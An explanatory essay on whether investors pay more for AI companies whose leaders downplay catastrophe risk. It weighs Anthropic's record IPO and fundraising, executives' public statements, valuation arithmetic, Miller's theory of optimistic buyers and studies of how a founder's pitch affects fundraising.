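# Do capital markets reward AI leaders who downplay catastrophe risk?

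## What is being asked, and how AI companies are priced

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence need outside money on a scale few industries have matched, and their chief executives disagree publicly about whether the technology could cause a catastrophe. Catastrophe risk means the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A warning leader is an executive who publicly stresses that risk, and a reassuring leader is one who publicly dismisses or minimises it. Both labels describe what people say, whatever they believe in private. One might expect investors to pay more for companies with reassuring leaders, because a warning that a product might kill its customers could deter them.

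Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is hard to reconcile with the idea that markets reward AI leaders who downplay catastrophe risk. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He wrote that within six to twelve months a badly behaved swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and that the possible damage would grow from there. Anthropic also told prospective shareholders in its prospectus that AI may threaten humanity. A prospectus is the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. On 19 November Anthropic made the largest stock market listing on record. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), raising $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic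 shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), compared with the $75 billion that Elon Musk's SpaceX had raised in June.

Given how investors price companies, the listing alone does not support the conclusion that warnings cost a company nothing, or that they raise its valuation.

### Where the leaders stand

Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) put Amodei at one end of the debate and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, at the other. Amodei has since moved further from Huang's position. On 30 November he asked for a "speed limit" on AI development and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model.

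Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. It also describes continued building as "imperative", so Altman does not go quite as far as Amodei. Altman had sounded much more optimistic in 2025.

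Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, holds a similar position to theirs. *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September he said the details of Amodei's plan needed refining but the "direction is correct". Musk, whose SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, also backed the plan that month. He has the longest record of the six. In 2024 he gave a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad", according to a list of executives' statements kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The same list, from July 2025, notes that xAI as a company had published nothing on extreme risks, so what a leader says can differ from what the firm officially says.

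Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is among the reassuring leaders, though his position is less simple than his critics suggest. On 16 September he wrote that every lab already has the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, and that Meta had held back its own AI agent for several months without asking rivals to do the same, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He rejects the coordinated slowdown. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026), a hostile essay, traces this position to his belief that people and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check.

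Huang goes furthest in dismissing the warnings. In a September television interview, he gave a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world and called them "irresponsible" (Hong 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). His estimate covered only 2030, and in the same interview he accepted that concerns about AI safety are legitimate. But he also said that the people issuing the warnings must have ulterior reasons, and none of the other five talks about them that way.

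This ordering holds for late 2026 but would have looked different two years earlier. When Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* surveyed the heads of the largest technology companies in late 2024, Musk was the only serving one who had explicitly said that AI could threaten human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had told an interviewer in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Andy Jassy of Amazon had written to shareholders about AI's benefits without mentioning extinction. Comparing a valuation with a leader's rhetoric therefore requires statements from the same month as the valuation.

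The ordering also matches what the companies sell. Huang sells chips and Zuckerberg sells advertising, while the leaders who warn of catastrophe run laboratories that build the most capable models. Not every leader's AI business is priced separately. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in early 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. Investors can buy xAI only as part of SpaceX, which also has a rocket business. Of the six, only Amodei and Altman head companies whose whole value depends on AI models.

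### How a private round sets a price

A private company has no daily share price, so its valuation is set when it sells new shares in a funding round. Usually one investor, the lead, agrees on a price per share with the company, and others buy at that price. The post-money valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. If investors pay $10 billion for 2% of a company, its post-money valuation is $500 billion, and its value before the investment is $490 billion.

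The $500 billion valuation in that example comes from applying the price a few buyers paid for a small stake to the entire company. Those buyers often get preferred shares, which are paid out before ordinary ones if things go badly. The valuation also doesn't show who declined to invest. If Amodei's essays had frightened an investor away, that investor would be missing from Anthropic's list of backers, but the price might hardly move as long as enough others wanted to invest.

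To compare companies of different sizes, investors divide value by revenue. AI companies grow so quickly that last year's accounts are a poor guide, so they tend to quote run-rate revenue, which is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. The revenue multiple is the company's value divided by its yearly revenue. In the private round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion post-money, the company had run-rate revenue of about $47 billion:

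$965 billion ÷ $47 billion ≈ 20.5

Investors were paying about $20.50 for each dollar of yearly revenue. They do that when they expect revenue to grow. If revenue doubled twice and the valuation stayed the same, the price would fall to about $5 per dollar of revenue.

The choice of revenue measure can affect a company's multiple more than anything else. If monthly revenue rises steadily from $1 billion in January to $4 billion in December, the company ends the year with a run-rate of $48 billion but actual revenue of only $30 billion. At a valuation of $960 billion, its multiple is 20 on the run-rate and 32 on actual revenue. Comparing one company's run-rate multiple with another's multiple of actual revenue could therefore produce a large "premium" that comes only from the difference in measures. Companies also differ in whether they count sales made through a cloud partner in full or only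 the share they keep.

Investors in these rounds have mixed motives. Venture funds invest pooled money from pension schemes, endowments and rich families, and they need a few enormous successes to make up for many failures. Cloud and chip companies buy stakes in AI developers that are also their customers. Amazon and Google, for example, each own part of Anthropic and sell it computing power. Such investors may accept a high price because some of their money comes back as sales. Sovereign funds, which invest for states, may want a stake in a strategic industry as well as a return. A chief executive's talk of extinction may not matter equally to all of these investors, and it may matter very little to a cloud company with a supply contract to protect.

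### What changes when a company lists

In a public listing, banks collect orders from large investors and the company settles on an offer price. Once trading begins, anyone with a brokerage account can buy or sell. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for members of the public. Doubters have more influence on the price than they did in the private rounds, because shareholders who lose faith can sell and, once shares are available to borrow, sceptics who never owned any can bet that the price will fall.

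Anthropic's share price swung widely on its first day of trading, though neither the company's message nor Amodei's views on catastrophe changed. The offer price of $83 implied a value of about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened shortly before noon at $111.50, valuing the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News. If investors had been marking the company down by, say, 5% because of Amodei's views, swings of this size would have hidden the effect.

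Estimates of even the closing value differ. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) uses the same $97 share price but gives a figure $450 billion lower. At that price, $1.75 trillion implies about 18 billion shares and $1.3 trillion about 13.4 billion. Analysts often disagree over whether to count shares that do not exist yet, such as those that employees can claim through options, and a disagreement of that kind probably explains a gap this wide. Any multiple calculated from the listing also depends on which share count is used.

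Many large buyers may not be choosing between AI leaders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted in June that most institutional investors would in effect buy the whole AI sector. A fund that holds Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta has backed Amodei, Huang and Zuckerberg.

### The optimism premium

The optimism premium is the extra price investors pay because a leader reassures, with product, revenue, growth and team held equal. It compares a company with a twin that differs only in what its chief executive says about catastrophe:

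optimism premium = value with a reassuring leader − value with a warning leader

Suppose the twins each have $10 billion of revenue, and investors value the reassuring one at $220 billion and the warning one at $200 billion. The premium is then $20 billion, or 10%. A negative premium would mean that investors reward warnings, and a premium of zero would mean that they ignore the subject.

Anthropic's fundraising cannot refute the premium for downplaying risk, because there is no otherwise identical company with a more soothing leader to compare it with. Investors paid 20.5 times run-rate revenue with Amodei in charge, a price consistent with the company's warnings having either lowered or raised its valuation. If investors would have paid 25 times under someone more soothing, Anthropic would have been worth about $1,175 billion, and the warnings lowered its valuation by $210 billion even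 though the round looked like a success. If they would have paid only 18 times, it would have been worth $846 billion, and the warnings raised its valuation by $119 billion.

A company's success under a reassuring leader also doesn't prove that markets reward reassurance. In the two years after ChatGPT's release, Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion, according to Obsolete, while Huang told a journalist that AI was no different from a microwave oven. But Nvidia also made the vast majority of the chips that companies used to train large models. Much of the demand came from AI laboratories, including those whose leaders warned about the risks, and it is hard to believe that they would have bought fewer chips if Huang had been gloomier about AI.

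Causation may also run in the other direction. Obsolete suggests that the founders of AI companies softened their language as the companies grew and investors, lawyers and regulators put pressure on them. If so, high valuations would go along with reassuring talk even if investors had never paid more for it. Comparing one company's price just before and just after its leader changes tone, or the prices of two laboratories with similar products and growth on the same date, would give stronger evidence, but markets allow only rough versions of these comparisons.

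### Words, capabilities and legal duties

Much of the argument about markets and AI risk fails to separate what a leader says, what the company can do, and what its lawyers require it to disclose. Amodei's announcement of 30 November combined the first two, giving a warning along with the news that pretraining of the next model had slipped from November to January. A shareholder who sold the next morning might have been reacting to the danger or to the delay. His September essay also combines the two, but a shareholder could take its news about the product as excellent, since it reports that AI has begun to help build its successors at Anthropic. An investor who pays more for the shares after reading that is paying for capability, and would presumably have paid as much if an optimistic executive had announced it.

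US securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the material risks to its business in passages known as risk factors. Lawyers draft these with future lawsuits in mind, because shareholders who lose money can sue over a risk that the company left out. A company whose leader downplays catastrophe risk may therefore publish warnings that the leader would never repeat on television, so a warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of how the leader talks about risk when raising money. Private funding rounds require no public document of this kind.

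Anthropic's legal form further complicates the comparison. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and Axios suggested this could lead some investors to discount the stock. Such a discount would come from the company's charter, so it would remain even if Amodei stopped giving warnings.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the leaders now warning about AI gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is a fair reply to Huang's suggestion of ulterior motives, but it has no bearing on the size of the optimism premium, because investors can value a company more or less highly for a statement whether or not the speaker means it.

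## The view that reassurance is rewarded

Investors value a company by the money they could get back, weighted by the chance of getting it. A leader who persuades them that the chance is higher should be able to sell shares for more. Suppose investors think an AI company will be worth $500 billion if all goes well and nothing if AI causes a catastrophe. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, they should pay up to $450 billion for the company. If a reassuring leader convinces them that the chance is 2%, they should pay up to $490 billion, an optimism premium of $40 billion, or about 9%.

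That arithmetic assumes that investors will change their minds because of what one executive says, but large investors have plenty of other people to ask. Another problem, which recurs throughout the case for reassurance, is that any danger from advanced AI would affect the whole industry. If Huang convinces investors that catastrophe is a fantasy, they should pay more for Anthropic as well as for Nvidia, so no valuation gap opens between companies whose leaders reassure and companies whose leaders warn.

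Markets can reward reassurance if investors infer from a leader's public statements how he will run his company. An executive who thinks the technology could kill people may hold back a product, turn down a customer or spend more on testing than rivals do. Amodei's delay to pretraining is an example, and its cost falls mainly on Anthropic's shareholders. Some investors have asked him to soften his public message, but that would not have made the training run start sooner.

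### Slowdowns, regulation and Huang's argument

Investors also worry that governments will slow AI down. A delay lowers a company's value even if the company loses no sales in the end. If investors want a 12% yearly return, a dollar that arrives a year late is worth about 89 cents. A one-year halt that pushed back all of a company's profits would cut its value by about 11%. If public warnings raised the chance of such a halt from 10% to 30%, the company would immediately lose about 2% of its value.

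Technology companies spend large sums to influence public opinion about AI. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into new Super PACs (political fundraising committees) to push pro-AI messages before the 2026 midterm elections. The White House was sympathetic to their position. On 14 September 2026, President Trump phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference, called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and said that a slowdown would only benefit China, according to the Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

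A law that halted the training of large models would bind companies whose leaders reassure as well as those whose leaders warn. If prices move because investors fear regulation, a warning from a prominent leader such as Amodei should hurt Meta's shareholders as well as Anthropic's, even though Zuckerberg is reassuring. A government that dislikes warnings might still treat a reassuring leader's company more favorably, which would benefit that company alone, but this advantage is hard to quantify.

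Well before the autumn's dispute over a slowdown, Huang was arguing that warnings do economic harm. On the *No Priors* podcast in January 2026, he complained that 90% of the messaging about AI concerned the end of the world, which he said was "scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer". Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026) noted that he also called the AI bubble a myth, so he was answering people who think AI shares are overpriced as well as people who think AI is too dangerous. Gizmodo objected that optimism alone does nothing to reduce the risks.

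His January remark is about total investment in AI. It could be true without any optimism premium, because investors frightened by the warnings may avoid every AI company, including Nvidia.

By September he had become blunter. At Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, he advised the industry to "run as fast as you can". He said new regulations were unnecessary because companies could hold back a product until they knew it was safe. In the television interview in which he called doomsday predictions irresponsible, he urged the use of existing laws over new rules for AI (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). According to Hong, he also said the companies calling for regulation were really "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". Within days he was saying "Enough predictions" and calling the predictions "hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough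 predictions*). He also described existential fears as a distraction without a basis in science (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*).

Huang does leave some room for caution. "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should," he said in the same interview. Hong (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* that Nvidia was stepping in to prevent further breaches by AI agents in early October. Huang treats safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve, and much of his disagreement with Amodei is about who should decide when to slow down.

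Nvidia has more to lose from a slowdown than the laboratories do. Demand for AI chips has made it the most valuable company in the world. A laboratory that pauses training can still charge customers for its existing models, while Nvidia needs to sell more hardware. Running existing models would still take chips, but orders for the next, larger training run would come later or not at all. Huang therefore has good reason to reassure people to protect Nvidia's sales, even if investors don't reward him for it. His reassurances are not evidence that he expects a higher revenue multiple.

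### Customers and recruits

Warnings might also put off potential customers and hires. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*, an opinion piece, argues that founders told the public their product could replace them or worse, and now seem baffled that the public believed it. It cites the one-sentence statement of May 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI, which Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed, and Altman's remark that year that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". A hospital manager who has to defend buying an AI system would probably prefer that the seller's chief executive had not said such things publicly. The warnings may also deter an engineer with several job offers, although some engineers will prefer the company that takes the danger seriously.

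This is plausible, but Anthropic reached its $47 billion run-rate with Amodei in charge, so even if his warnings drove some customers away, enough others came. Extra sales also would not be part of the optimism premium, because an investor who looked only at the accounts would pay the same price for them.

### Why the most optimistic buyers can set the price

In 1977 the economist Edward Miller gave a reason why optimism might affect share prices more than average opinion does. When investors disagree about a share and the pessimists cannot bet against it, they don't buy it, so the price reflects what the optimists think.

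Suppose five investors value a share in a company at $150, $120, $100, $80 and $50. The company has three shares to sell, and each investor can buy at most two. Above $120, only the most optimistic investor will buy, which leaves one share unsold. At $120, the second investor will buy it. Below $120, those two investors want four shares, so they bid the price up. The price settles at $120, although the average estimate is $100. It would stay there even if the two most pessimistic investors lowered their estimates to zero.

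Now suppose anyone who thinks the price is too high can sell short, which means borrowing one share and selling it in the hope of buying it back later for less. At $120 three investors would do so, putting more shares on the market than buyers want, so the price falls to $100. At that price the two optimists hold four shares, the two doubters have each sold one borrowed share, and the investor in the middle holds the remaining one.

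| Change to the example | What the five think a share is worth | Average | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (three shares, no short selling) | $150, $120, $100, $80, $50 | $100 | $120 |
| Each doubter can short one share | $150, $120, $100, $80, $50 | $100 | $100 |
| Opinions are further apart | $190, $140, $100, $60, $10 | $100 | $140 |
| A reassuring leader calms the two doubters | $150, $120, $100, $95, $90 | $111 | $120 |
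| The company sells seven shares | $150, $120, $100, $80, $50 | $100 | $80 |
| It sells seven and its leader calms the two doubters | $150, $120, $100, $95, $90 | $111 | $95 |

Miller's argument is weaker support for reassurance than it first appears. When the company has only three shares to sell, calming the doubters raises the average valuation by $11 but leaves the price unchanged, because the doubters would not buy either way. By the same logic, a warning that frightens only the doubters would not lower the price. Reassurance raises the price if it makes the enthusiasts keener, but they may need little reassuring.

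The result changes when a company needs a lot of money. *Divergence of Opinion and Risk*, an older paper that Cambridge University Press put online in 2009, states that the optimistic minority sets the price only as long as it can buy all the shares on offer. With seven shares to sell, the company has to attract the investor who started at $80, and reassuring that investor raises the price by $15. AI companies are much closer to this case than most start-ups. A founder who needs $1 million can look for one optimist, but Anthropic had to sell $81.3 billion of shares in its listing, and optimists alone may not have that much to spend.

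Miller's assumption about short selling fits private funding rounds well, since an outsider has no practical way to borrow and sell a private company's shares. Researchers have tested his prediction on the stock market by checking whether shares that investors disagree about later earn low returns, as they should if optimists had overpaid. In *Differences of Opinion and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, Diether, Malloy and Scherbina (2001) sorted US shares each month from 1983 to 2000 into five groups by how much analysts' profit forecasts differed. The most disputed group earned 9.48% a year less than the least disputed. Chen, Hong and Stein measured disagreement by the number of investors holding a share, reasoning that when few hold it, many pessimists are not trading it (CFA Institute's *Breadth of Ownership and Stock Returns (Digest Summary)* (2003) summarizes their reasoning). They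 too found that returns were lower after the number of holders fell, as Miller would predict.

In other economists' models, the bias disappears because professional traders know that pessimists are missing from the market, work out their views and adjust the price accordingly. Diether and colleagues think this expects too much of real traders, and their results favour Miller. However, analysts' forecasts also diverge when a company is hard to predict, so the measure captures more than disagreement. The effect was strongest among small companies and those whose shares had done poorly over the past year, and neither description fits Nvidia or Anthropic. Companies of their size could still show a small effect, but it is unreasonable to expect 9% a year.

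### What studies of fundraising measured

Research on start-ups offers more direct evidence on how a founder's message affects investors. In *Do Disruptive Visions Pay Off?*, van Balen, Tarakci and Sood studied 918 Israeli start-ups founded between 2013 and 2016. Two assistants scored each company's vision statement on how far it promised to overturn its market. The researchers then compared each company's score with its first funding round, controlling for factors such as its age, its sector and whether a founder had started a company before.

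Start-ups with bolder visions were more likely to get funding but received less of it. A rise of one standard deviation in the score (roughly, the step from an average statement to a clearly bolder one) went with 22% better odds of funding and 24% less money for those that got it. Only 14.8% of the start-ups received any investment, so the better odds would give an average company a chance of about 17.5%. Funded start-ups received $87,000 less in a typical seed round, the earliest kind, and $361,000 less in a typical Series A, the larger round that usually follows. Taking both effects into account, a bolder start-up could expect about 10% less money overall. The evidence for the smaller amounts was firmer than the evidence for the better odds, which only just passed the usual statistical threshold.

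Founders who write bold statements may differ in other ways, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They showed 203 people with some investing experience a profile of a fictitious company and randomly varied its vision statement. A disruptive vision more than doubled the odds that a participant would invest. But participants who read the disruptive version offered about 25% less for a 20% stake, after adjusting for the higher returns it led them to hope for. Because the stake was fixed, a lower offer implies a lower valuation of the whole company. No other fundraising research here comes as close to measuring a price.

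In a UC Riverside press release (2018), Sood said the results suggest that founders looking for large sums should perhaps keep their "disruptive plans quiet". AI laboratories need very large sums, and a warning that AI might take control from humanity describes extreme disruption. On that reading, the study supports the view that investors reward reassurance.

But reassuring leaders in AI promise disruption too. Huang wants the industry to run as fast as it can, and he is promising investors much more than a modest improvement on existing products. The Israeli study compared ambitious companies with modest ones, so a laboratory that warns of catastrophe and one that reassures might score much the same on its scale. No item on the scale measured whether a founder said the product could hurt anyone. The start-ups that found backers also typically raised only about $900,000, which is tiny by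 AI standards.

*Persuading Investors* (Hu and Ma, 2025) examines tone instead of ambition. Hu and Ma collected 1,139 videos that start-ups made between 2010 and 2019 when applying to five American accelerators, programmes that give young companies a little money and help. The median video lasted 68 seconds. They used software to score the founders' faces, voices and words, then combined the scores into one measure of how positive each pitch was.

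Pitches that were one standard deviation more positive had a funding rate three percentage points higher, an increase of about 35% from 8.52%. The penalty for gloomy faces was larger than the reward for happy ones, which ought to concern leaders who often talk about extinction. But the penalty for a less positive pitch was nine times as large for all-female teams as for all-male teams. The six AI leaders compared in the previous section are all men, so the average result probably overstates how much a more positive manner would help them.

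The measure is even less useful here because it depends mostly on the voice, especially how excited and pleasant the speaker sounds, and very little on the choice of words. A founder who sounded enthusiastic could score well while describing a disaster. The accelerators also paid every successful applicant in a given year the same fixed amount, so positivity could win a founder a place but not a larger payment.

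Altman had shown by 2015 that a leader can be pessimistic about the world while remaining optimistic about business. He told a conference that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world," then added that there would be great companies in the meantime. Capital Brief quotes this as an example of talk that alarms the public, though it may have sounded like a good pitch to an investor.

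Hu and Ma also found that, among the start-ups that got funding, those with more positive pitches hired more slowly, were less likely to raise more venture capital and were less likely to survive. They attribute this to investors holding founders who come across well to a lower standard. To see why, they had 102 master's students at Yale watch ten pitches each, choose which companies to back and estimate their chances. The students wrongly thought the positive teams were more likely to survive. Mistaken beliefs of this kind accounted for about 82% of the effect of tone on their choices, and simply liking the positive pitches accounted for the other 18%.

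If reassurance about catastrophe also works by misleading investors about a company's prospects, it should work best when they have little other evidence, as with a start-up that has a one-minute video and no sales. By 2026, investors in the large AI laboratories could look at tens of billions of dollars in revenue, which was probably much more informative than a leader's tone.

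## The view that warnings are rewarded

Many critics of AI labs believe talk of catastrophe helps the companies raise money. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about dangers such as AI systems acting on their own and people using AI for mass destruction. Seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, published that May, called the essay "a pitch deck too".

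The timing is weak evidence because investors usually take weeks to negotiate a round that large and had probably settled most of the terms before the essay appeared. The critics need a reason why a warning would appeal to investors, and they have several plausible ones.

### Danger as a sign of power

A company that says its technology could overpower humanity is also saying that the technology is very capable. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history. He writes that an AI that could wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails.

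A warning can raise a company's price even if it makes investors more worried about catastrophe. In the earlier example of a company worth $500 billion if all goes well, a warning that raises investors' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 10% cuts the price from $490 billion to $450 billion. But the warning may also persuade them that AI is more powerful than they had thought, and so that success is worth more than $500 billion. If they now put it above about $544 billion, an increase of only 9%, the warning has raised the price, because 90% of $544 billion is $490 billion.

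Some investors may ignore the risk of catastrophe when choosing shares, since money would be useless to them afterwards whichever shares they had bought. They would treat a warning only as good news about the product.

However, investors can learn how capable Claude is by using it or by looking at its sales, so it is unclear how much more they learn from an essay about extinction. A powerful model may also make little money. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, a generally admiring analysis of the company's strategy, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open-source developers, mostly Chinese, then imitate and give away. A warning about AI in general also makes every laboratory look powerful, including Zuckerberg's, so it gives Anthropic an advantage over its rivals only if investors think Anthropic's model is more dangerous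 than theirs.

### Buying AI to defend against AI

Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, argued in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* in September 2026 that customers who fear AI may have to buy more of it. He reasoned that if the models are dangerous enough, companies and governments must spend money on AI to defend themselves, turning an optional purchase into a "must buy". Singh also thought the publicity was useful for an IPO roadshow, the meetings where a company pitches its shares to large investors before listing.

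In April, Altman had used the same reasoning to accuse Anthropic of marketing through fear. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb and then offers to sell people a shelter for $100 million. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, but he conceded that some of the safety concerns were real.

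This argument is much stronger for hacking than for extinction. A bank can use an AI model to find the flaws in its software before an attacker does, but no supplier can sell it protection against extinction. A bank that Amodei has frightened can also buy from Google instead of his company, and Axios itself describes the extra spending as good for "any AI company". Unless customers prefer to buy from the company that warned them, leaders who downplay the risk benefit as much as leaders who warn about it.

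### A reputation for care

Customers might prefer a company that warns of catastrophe because it seems more careful. A hospital manager who dislikes hearing about extinction may still feel safer defending a contract with the supplier that worries most about its product. The New Republic describes Anthropic's claim to be the responsible laboratory as a "competitive moat", an advantage that rivals find hard to copy. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the company used its limits on military work to build a similar reputation.

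Even Newport (2026), a hostile critic, wrote in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop* that Anthropic's refusal in April to release a model called Mythos to the public had strengthened its image as a safety-conscious company, though it had also caused great fear. According to Anthropic's statement of 6 April 2026, the number of businesses spending more than $1 million a year with the company rose from just over 500 in February to more than 1,000 in under two months. Nobody has shown how many of these customers chose Anthropic for its caution rather than for the quality of its coding tool.

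Stratechery puts more emphasis on recruitment. It argues that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe they are the people most concerned about the dangers, and that researchers want to work for a company where they can build something momentous and feel they are acting responsibly. OpenAI lost many of its staff to Anthropic. If Stratechery is right, warnings may have helped Anthropic hire stronger staff and increase its sales. That would raise its value, but not through the optimism premium, which is a difference in value between companies with equal teams and revenue.

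Policies justified by safety can also annoy customers. In June Anthropic said it would keep records of all use of its newest model for 30 days, even use by businesses whose records it had promised not to keep. It also planned to weaken the model's answers to requests for help building advanced AI, without telling users. It soon replaced that plan with one under which it tells users when their request goes to a different model.

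### Rules that large companies can afford

Warnings may lead governments to pass laws that only large companies can afford to follow. Suppose a new law requires safety testing that costs each developer $100 million a year. That is about 0.2% of Anthropic's $47 billion run-rate revenue in May 2026, but half the revenue of a competitor with $200 million in revenue. Investors would then have reason to pay more for Anthropic because it would face fewer competitors.

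In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues almost the reverse, that warnings have brought AI companies weaker rules. He writes for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. He compares AI executives to tobacco executives, who asked for more research when evidence mounted against cigarettes in the 1950s. AI executives, he argues, instead talk about future threats, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem minor. His main evidence is that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed, and months later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

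That sequence doesn't establish that the warnings weakened the law, since companies had other ways to lobby against it. Kayser-Bril also doubts that the executives coordinated; he thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it. Investors could profit from either strict or weak rules, but a theory that counts both as rewards for warnings is very hard to refute.

In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on AI developers. If they had expected such rules to protect them from smaller rivals, they should have welcomed the bill.

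### The charge of "doom marketing"

Amodei answered the critics in a Bloomberg interview in June 2026. According to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026), he said that he discussed remedies in every interview, and blamed three-second clips on social media for making his warnings look like a marketing stunt. He said that "no doom is coming" but that people should see the problem in advance. The remedies he listed concerned jobs and taxes. Huang's latest attack had also been about jobs. He had called it ridiculous to predict that AI would wipe out half of them, and accused executives who said such things of having a "God complex". The exchange therefore has limited bearing on catastrophe risk.

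Amodei's reply also concerns his motives, which investors may not care about. Serazio allows that the warnings could be sincere and still work as advertising, "intentional or not". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning, insisted that the warning was not a marketing stunt. His resignation makes him easier to believe, but an investor could still read the warning as proof that Anthropic has remarkable technology.

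Other critics think the companies' behaviour shows that they don't believe their warnings. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, argues that a company that believed its warnings would stop work at once, and that one that did not would be frightening millions of people to enrich its shareholders. This leaves out a third possibility, that a company believes the danger is real but keeps working because it expects less careful rivals to carry on without it. The New Republic criticised Amodei's proposals, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, as too modest for someone who feared disaster within a year or two. That complaint was reasonable in May, but it is weaker now that he has asked the whole industry to slow down and delayed his own company's next model.

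### Why so few technology leaders warned

Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, objects to the sales-pitch theory. If warnings raised valuations, he argues, the heads of the largest technology companies should have been giving them constantly. He surveyed their statements in December 2024 and found that most dismissed the danger. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". In 2014, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

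The leaders of the AI laboratories had also become more optimistic. In February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but in November 2023 he said, "I think it's going to be great." In October 2024 Amodei published a long essay about how well things could go, partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer". He is unlikely to have done so if he thought that reputation was raising his company's valuation.

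This is a strong argument against the idea that markets reward warnings from every company, but it is less conclusive for the laboratories. Amazon and Meta have large existing businesses that new regulation could hurt, while almost all of Anthropic's value depends on how powerful AI becomes, so the same warning could hurt Amazon's and Meta's shares but help Anthropic's. The objection also shows only what executives thought markets would reward, and they may have been wrong. The pattern has partly reversed since 2024. Altman and Amodei gave some of their starkest warnings in the autumn of 2026, just as Anthropic was going public.

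### Mythos and the cost of a warning

Any executive can call a product dangerous, so investors have reason to discount the words. They should take a warning more seriously when it could hurt the company. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action that would hurt the sender if it failed to follow through. A company can tie its hands with a public promise, spend money it will never recover (a sunk cost), commit to a future cost (which CSET calls an installment cost), or accept an upfront cost that it may earn back (a reducible cost).

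Anthropic's most expensive warning before the autumn came on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to put the model on general sale. The system card, a technical report that Anthropic published with the model, attributes the decision to a large increase in capabilities. The company feared that hackers would use Mythos to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes how the company instead gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free usage for its customers and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

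The Next Web's *Anthropic attracts $800 billion valuation offers as revenue hits $30 billion* (2026) argues that withholding Mythos served as a "credibility marker for investors", whether or not the model was too powerful to release. Withholding a model is, by itself, poor evidence that it is powerful. Suppose a laboratory with a powerful model would lose $2 billion in sales by waiting two months, and one with a mediocre model would lose $50 million. If looking dangerous adds $10 billion to a valuation, both gain by waiting, and the laboratory with the mediocre model gives up far less in sales.

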